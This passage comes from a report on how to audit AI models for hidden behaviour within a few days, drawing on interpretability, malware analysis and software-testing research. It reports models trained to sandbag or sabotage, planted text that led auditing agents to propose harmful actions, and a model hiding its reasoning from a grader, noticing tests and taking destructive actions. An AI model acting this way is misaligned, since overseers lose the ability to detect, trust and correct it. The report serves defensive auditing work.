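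This arrangement is a guess based on a correlation. A better test would give two groups of people the same attribution graph. One group would get labels, while the other would get summaries and write its own labels from them. Both groups would predict what the model does on new prompts. If the second group predicted better, writing the labels would have caused some of the improvement.

People can also help where agents are weak. HyVE's failures suggest that a person should review a planned experiment before it runs and ask what result would disprove the agent's hypothesis. Anthropic's investigator fixated on early ideas, so a person could start several runs with different hypotheses instead of extending a single run.

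Some evidence suggests that a person and an agent can work well together. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent examined five models. The pair identified all three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and did not flag the two harmless ones. The saboteurs had not learned to hide what they did, so this task was easier than most of *AuditBench*, and the study did not compare the pair with a person or an agent working alone.

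### Checking an assistant that reads faster

Testing an assistant's conclusions is usually quicker than rereading everything it read, which would save no time. For example, if an assistant's explanation for Gemma's mistake is the parameter names, anyone can test this by changing the names and collecting 30 new answers. They don't have to trust the assistant or understand how it reached its conclusion. Karvonen and colleagues' agents ran investigations of this kind, with 5 to 15 experiments each, for about one or two dollars.

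An assistant's record of its work can reveal other problems, as it did with the 12 reports that rested on almost no evidence. When the assistant studies a network, the record should list the features it examined, the inputs it examined them on, and the experiments that failed. A short record is a good reason to reject the report, though a long one doesn't prove that the work was careful.

An assistant may count the same piece of evidence more than once. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studied programs with text planted to mislead an assistant. One checking method treated every record as separate support and accepted 23 of 40 false claims. Another method, which first grouped records by origin, accepted none of the false claims and all 40 claims that had real support.

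The same rule makes sense for networks. A feature's label, the label's score and an assistant's summary may all come from the same text extracts, so together they should count as little more than one piece of evidence. An experiment that changes the feature gives separate support, but a second assistant's agreement may not, because both assistants may have memorised the same published result. GPT-5, which judged the answers in Haklay and colleagues' study, showed signs of having memorised the same circuit as Claude.

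Planted text could also affect an audit through the auditing agent, which reads what its target writes. In 35 of 40 cases without safeguards, the two models Santos-Grueiro tested proposed a harmful action that the planted text called for. They still did so in 15 cases when the system presented the text purely as data. A separate check on permissions blocked all 15 and allowed all 40 legitimate requests. An auditing agent should therefore not be able to change its own instructions or tools because of something the target wrote.

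An assistant's stated confidence can help a person choose what to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that auditors can set aside an oracle's low-confidence answers if the confidence scores are accurate on average. Some confident answers will still be wrong. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists invented and vague answers among the tool's main problems, and the improved training it describes made the tool only marginally more capable.

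For claims that are too numerous to check one by one, a person can check a random sample. If 5% of an assistant's claims are wrong, the chance that a sample of 20 contains at least one wrong claim is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

and it takes a sample of 45 to raise the chance to 90%. Sampling estimates how often the assistant is wrong, but it can easily miss the one error that matters, so a person should still check every claim that the conclusion depends on.

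Sampling also can't reveal what the assistant overlooked. To estimate how much it overlooks, auditors can give it a mix of harmless models and models with planted behaviours, then count its misses and false alarms. *AuditBench* shows that the result depends strongly on how researchers planted the behaviour, so the test should cover several kinds of training, including training models not to confess.

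## Auditing a large model in a few days

An assistant can shorten the reading, but an auditor with one working week still has to leave most of a model unread. At 30 seconds per feature, someone who did nothing else for 40 hours would read 4,800 features, and a large sparse autoencoder can have a million. The auditor has to choose which few to read. Malware analysts make similar choices every week because they receive more suspicious files than they can examine.

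### How malware analysts get through a queue

Yong Wong, Landen and colleagues (2021), in *An Inside Look into the Practice of Malware Analysis*, interviewed 21 professionals from 18 companies for about an hour each. They most often reported analysing between 5 and 20 samples (suspicious files) a week, which would leave two to eight hours for each sample if they did nothing else in a 40-hour week.

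Malware analysts save time mainly by deciding what not to analyse. Automated tools first scan each sample for traces of known malware, such as the internet addresses it contacts, and variants of a known family go to the back of the queue. Of 21 analysts, ten gave priority to new samples, and one of them explained that most malware is active for only hours or days. Fourteen said that recognising a variant was still difficult.

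How far malware analysts go with a sample depends on what they need from it. One analyst wanted only to block harmful files, so they collected addresses and file fingerprints and stopped there. Analysts who tracked the methods of particular attackers usually went on to read code, and three of them followed malware for months.

The five most common workflows all involved running the malware sample. One analyst runs it first in a virtual machine (a simulated computer), then on a physical computer in case the malware detected the simulation, and reads the code only if neither run shows anything. The reverse engineers Votipka and colleagues watched relied more on reading code and ran programs mainly to answer specific questions.

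Fifteen analysts ran each malware sample for less than five minutes, because they had many to run and limited computing resources. Some malware evades a short run by waiting, and other malware attacks only computers with a particular language or time zone. Analysts respond by patching out these checks or by making the test machine resemble the intended victim's. An auditor can similarly vary the language, date, tools and apparent user in test prompts. But malware can check only a limited number of settings on a computer, whereas almost any phrase could be a model's trigger.

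Another analyst warned that people who don't know how Windows normally behaves can misread the results of a test run. This is a good reason to test an earlier or similar model alongside the one under audit.

### What people give up when they hurry

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers. Among those that measured efficiency, seven found that time pressure improved it, two that it helped only up to a point, and two that it made efficiency worse. Nine papers found that quality fell under time pressure. Three found that it rose, but two of these results could easily be due to chance and the third was a simple correlation.

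Under time pressure, developers work faster but also skip reviews, tests and documentation. At one telecommunications company, time pressure was the root cause of 40% of defects, including 70% of those involving wrong or inefficient algorithms and 17% of those involving missing or wrong functions. If audits follow the same pattern, haste will most harm the parts that need careful reasoning, such as explaining how a circuit works.

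Moderate time pressure may do little harm. In an experiment reported in *Time Pressure* (Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues, 2014), 54 people reviewed requirements and wrote test cases. They got more done per hour under time pressure, and their work showed no significant loss of quality.

Several people in a hurry can also do better than one person with plenty of time. In *More Testers*, Mäntylä and Itkonen had 130 students look for software defects by hand, some with a two-hour limit and some without. Five students with two hours each together found 71% more defects than one student who took 9.9 hours.

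This works only if people miss different things. Mäntylä and Itkonen cite earlier data in which one tester found 56.5% of defects on average and two found 73.0%. If a tester had the same chance of finding every defect, two testers working separately would find

1 − (1 − 0.565)² ≈ 81%

The real figure is lower, probably because some defects are hard for everyone to find. In another cited experiment, one person who inspected software for four hours found 18% of the defects, while two people who spent two hours each found 16%. Splitting the time between two people is therefore not always better than giving it all to one. More people also produce more duplicate and mistaken reports, which somebody has to sort through.

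One easy precaution is to require people to write down their reasons. Kuutila and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose software to buy. Those under time pressure looked less at details and felt less confident. But the people who searched for information best were those who had a time limit and also had to explain their choice in writing.

These studies are about building, testing and buying software, so they are only indirect evidence about audits. Manual testing is probably the closest match, because testers, like auditors, look for problems without knowing what they will find.

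### Keeping track of guesses

Reverse engineers under time pressure also lose track of their own work. Henry and Peterson (2020), in *Exploring Provenance Needs in Software Reverse Engineering*, interviewed experienced reverse engineers in digital forensics who had difficulty managing their hypotheses, organising their results and reporting their findings. Many worked on isolated networks, where sharing files with colleagues was hard.

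*Analytic Provenance for Software Reverse Engineers* (Henry, 2020) presents SensorRE, an addition to an existing analysis tool. SensorRE automatically records a reverse engineer's steps and displays them as a graph and a storyboard. Experts and graduate students found it easy to use, and it improved how they explored a program, but this does not necessarily mean their conclusions were more correct.

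An auditor could start with a plain text file. Each entry would contain a guess, the result that would disprove it, the time the auditor expects to need, and what happened. For example:

> I suspect the model gives worse answers when the prompt mentions a test. If so, removing the mention should raise its score. I expect checking this to take two hours.

The second sentence is the most useful, because it makes the auditor choose a test before seeing any results. Automatic records are better for details that people forget to write down, such as which features they looked at and dismissed. Over several audits, these records would show where auditors lose time, as mouse tracking in *RE-Mind* did for people reading small binaries.

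### Human auditors with a time limit

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, put human auditors under realistic time limits. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. A red team of three or four people prepared five language models and trained two of them to do worse on some tests than they could. The other three were harmless, although the red team gave two of them odd habits to arouse suspicion. A blue team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

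The idea came from an earlier exercise in 2025, in which auditors searched for a model's hidden objective without knowing how its developers had trained it. That exercise did not include harmless models designed to cause false alarms, but a real auditor needs to avoid false alarms too, since most models may have no hidden objective.

The blue team had the models' weights and test results, and a weaker model they knew to be harmless. They did not have the training data or the original models, and under the rules they could not compare the suspect models with each other. In the first stage, they had 160 person-hours and could query the models and read their activations, but could not train them or use gradients, which ruled out gradient-based attribution. In the second stage, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models on up to 16 correct answers for each test. The two stages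 together came to 48 person-hours per model.

After the first stage, the team was right about only one model. They suspected all three harmless models and recommended one of the sandbaggers as the only model fit for use. They had relied mostly on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, but had also used linear probes, which are simple detectors for a chosen pattern in activations. The probes would have led to somewhat better verdicts, but they also raised false alarms, and the team did not trust them enough to use their results.

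After the second stage, the blue team were right about two models. They identified the sandbagger they had missed, because training it on a single correct answer raised its scores, and they cleared one harmless model. But they withdrew their earlier, correct verdict on the other sandbagger.

They ran out of time to use this training method on two of the five tests, and they didn't use it at all on one of the models. Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that these checks would probably have corrected the verdicts on two more models. Trying each promising check briefly on every model might therefore have worked better than studying some models thoroughly and others hardly at all.

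The blue team's experience with probes suggests that auditors should test their tools before an audit begins. The team had time to prepare beforehand but still could not tell how much to trust the probes' scores. A team should not spend audit hours on a tool whose results it would not act on.

The audit involved one team and two sandbagging models, which the red team had deliberately trained to deceive testers. Accidental sandbagging might be easier to find, or harder if a model adapted to the auditors' methods.

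### Interpretability in pre-release assessments

Developers have used interpretability in their own assessments, sometimes under tight deadlines. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a document about the model's abilities and safety tests, describes a 24-hour review of an early version, the company's first such review. Before staff began to use the model widely, Anthropic wanted some assurance that it would not damage the company's systems.

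According to *claude mythos preview*, an online summary of the card, a team with alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about 12 small assessments in parallel. In one, the team replayed a week of real requests from staff to coding agents. A one-day review is more practical when its purpose is narrow, because the team can test the model on the work it is about to do.

The model passed a one-day review, and staff began using it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic reports that it found problems in its own safety processes after staff had used the model, and that early internal versions took some problematic actions. A review this short can support a decision about limited use, but it is weak evidence that a model will behave well everywhere.

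The full system card, with about 30 pages on the model's internals, appeared six weeks after internal use began. *White-Box Interpretability*, another online summary, describes how Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Anthropic then used gradient attribution to find the features that mattered for a given action. These features had labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion".

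Interpretability was a fairly small part of the case for the model's safety. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) bases its assessment of the model's alignment on an alignment audit, trial use by staff, monitoring of training, experience with earlier models, and tests of the model's ability to act covertly. It describes the interpretability work on recent models as "limited" and treats it as additional reassurance.

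In a later example, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses indicated the model was aware these actions were transgressive while it took them. Behavioural tests can show that such actions occur, but they are less useful for determining whether the model has misunderstood what it may do. The difference matters to developers because misunderstanding the rules and disregarding them probably need different remedies.

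### Yona's time limits

An auditor can usually think of more ways to investigate a model than there is time to try. In *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yona describes a procedure for choosing between them. The reverse engineer puts the goal, such as finding a flaw in a particular system, at the centre of a mind map, breaks it into smaller goals, and lists as many ways of reaching each as possible. They then pick one after roughly comparing how much each is likely to help and how much effort it would take.

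The reverse engineer then predicts how long this route will take and concentrates on it. Each morning they write down a question and try to answer it by evening. They add new ideas to the map so that these don't interrupt the work. When the predicted time is up, they return to the map and switch to the most promising route, even if they still have ideas for the current one. The new route may be one they have already tried.

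Yona's reason is that people in the middle of a problem can't easily tell whether they are close to a solution or wasting their time. A simple calculation shows why the clock helps. Suppose a route has a 50% chance of leading to the answer, and if it does, the reverse engineer has an 80% chance of finding the answer within the predicted four hours. If four hours pass without success, the chance that the answer lies on this route falls to

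(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5) ≈ 17%

A new route with a 30% chance of working is now a better choice. But if the other routes have only a 10% chance each, the reverse engineer should continue with the first or come back to it later.

The weak point is the time prediction. Kuutila and colleagues identify poor estimates as a main cause of time pressure in software projects, and auditors have much less experience to base theirs on. When the predicted time runs out, an auditor should therefore compare the routes again rather than conclude that the current one has failed. If several predictions in a row are too short, the remaining ones probably are too.

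Yona calls this a personal workflow that other reverse engineers may not share. Yona has found that going through it with students who are stuck usually gets them moving again, but this is one practitioner's experience. The willingness to give up also has some experimental support. Kuutila and colleagues cite a study in which people under high time pressure were less inclined to continue a failing software project.

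### Whether to test behaviour first

Auditors have good reason to start with behaviour. A prompt takes seconds to run and needs no feature labels. The model's behaviour is also what matters in the end, and a suspicious answer gives the auditor something to explain with attribution. In *AuditBench*, the tools that helped the auditing agent most sent the target model many varied prompts. Most malware analysts also begin by running a sample or doing a quick static check before they read the code in detail.

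A model may behave well during tests and badly elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues' blue team missed one sandbagger in the first stage because its transcripts convincingly imitated a weaker model's. Models may also detect that they are being tested. According to *claude mythos preview*, Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview's internals found signs that the model was considering the possibility that it was being tested, without saying so, in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests.

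A model can also leave its reasoning out of what it writes. IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from the grader. None of this appeared in its scratchpad, where it normally writes out its reasoning.

This objection is strongest against auditors who stop after behavioural tests. It is not a reason to begin with features, since internal methods also raised false alarms in Taylor and colleagues' exercise. A sensible compromise is to test behaviour first, within a time limit, and then look inside the model even if its answers seem harmless.

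### A 40-hour plan

The plan below is one way to divide 40 person-hours between a main auditor, who works 34 hours, and a second reader, who works six. It assumes that they have the weights, an earlier version of the model, and a sparse autoencoder with a million labelled features, and that they have already set up and tested their tools. The hours are judgements, and an auditor with a narrower question could change them.

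| Step | Person-hours | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Overview | 8 | After eight hours, or sooner if two hours of varied tests reveal nothing new |
| Triage | 6 | After 720 features; leave a ranked list early if 100 in a row look irrelevant |
| Experiments | 14 | After two hours on any one guess, then compare it with the others |
| Second reader | 6 | After three hours of separate work and three of checking |
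| Report | 6 | Begin once the other steps have used 34 hours, even if some guesses remain open |

The main auditor spends the first hour drawing Yona's map and writing down predicted times. The next five hours go to behavioural tests. An auditing agent can run most of these, including overnight, but the auditor has to read enough of its transcripts to check its claims. The tests should vary the apparent setting, as malware analysts do, and include the earlier version of the model for comparison. In the last two hours, the auditor compares the internals of the two versions and runs attribution on the most suspicious answers. This produces ranked lists of features.

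**Triage.** An auditor who spends 30 seconds on each feature can read 720 in six hours. These could be the 300 that differ most from the earlier version, the 300 that contributed most to suspicious answers, and 120 picked at random. If there were no suspicious answers to attribute, the auditor could instead read 300 more features from the comparison between versions.

The random features give a rough idea of what the ranked lists miss. If a share *p* of all features were suspicious, the chance of seeing none in a random sample of 120 would be

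(1 − *p*)¹²⁰

If 2.5% of a model's features were harmful, a random sample of 120 would have about a 5% chance of containing none of them. So even if all 120 look harmless, as many as 2.5% of the others might not be, which is 25,000 in a million features.

Fourteen hours of experiments allow seven two-hour slots. For each guess, the auditor writes down what would disprove it and then tries the quickest test, which is usually changing the prompt and collecting new answers. If the guess survives, the auditor tries ablation or activation patching next. If the client is worried about hidden abilities, one slot should go to training a copy of the model on a few correct answers, the method that worked best in Taylor and colleagues' exercise. Higher scores after this training don't prove sandbagging, because harmless models sometimes improved too.

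Attribution graphs take too long for a first look. Each graph takes about three hours and one in four gives a useful result, so they make sense only for a guess that already warrants a second slot. The last of the seven slots should stay free for whatever the second reader finds.

A **second reader** begins before the experiments end and spends three hours with the model and the raw results, without seeing the main auditor's conclusions. Someone who has read the conclusions first is more likely to look for evidence that fits them. The second reader then spends another three hours trying to disprove the claims that matter most.

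Whether the second reader uses different methods probably matters less. In the software testing data that Mäntylä and Itkonen cite, pairs using different techniques found 74.8% of defects, and pairs using the same one found 72.1%. In a thesis on teamwork, Wong observes that reverse engineers often work in teams to divide the workload and use each person's strengths, but that their field lacks the established collaboration practices that software developers have.

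**Report.** Writing gets six hours because documentation is one of the first things people skip under pressure, and reverse engineers already find reporting difficult. A good log makes the writing quicker. The report should cover the guesses that failed, the ones the auditor never tested, and the features nobody read. Taylor and colleagues could say which of the blue team's missing checks mattered because they knew which ones the team had not run.

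The support for these steps varies a good deal:

| Step | Tool wanted | Main support | Tested on networks or inferred from software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overview | An agent that runs many varied prompts on two versions of a model | *AuditBench*; Yong Wong and colleagues | Varied prompts tested on networks, with an agent as the auditor; the order of work inferred |
| Triage | One ranked list that combines attribution with differences between versions, with examples beside each label | Anthropic's use of attribution; the fast readers in *RE-Mind* | Ranking methods tested on networks; how people should read the lists inferred |
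| Experiments | A log with a timer, linked to tools for changing prompts and activations | Yona's workflow; Henry | Interventions tested on networks; the log and time limits inferred |
| Second reader | A copy of the raw results without the first reader's conclusions | Mäntylä and Itkonen | Inferred |
| Report | A log that fills in a list of open guesses and unread features | Henry and Peterson; Taylor and colleagues | Problems with reporting inferred; the cost of missing checks seen in an audit of networks |

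The tested parts are mostly about what tools can do, while the inferred parts are mostly about how people work. An organisation that audits models regularly could test the inferred parts with little extra work. It could give some auditors the time limits and others the same total hours without them. Both groups could audit models with planted behaviours, so that the organisation can check their findings against known answers.

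Such tests would also show how much a clean result is worth. Suppose one model in ten has a serious hidden behaviour, and the plan finds it half the time and never raises a false alarm. If an audit finds nothing, the chance that the model has such a behaviour is

(0.1 × 0.5) ÷ (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9) ≈ 5%

The week's work would cut the risk from 10% to about 5%. If the plan found only one in five hidden behaviours, the risk would still be about 8%, and the client might reasonably pay for a second week.
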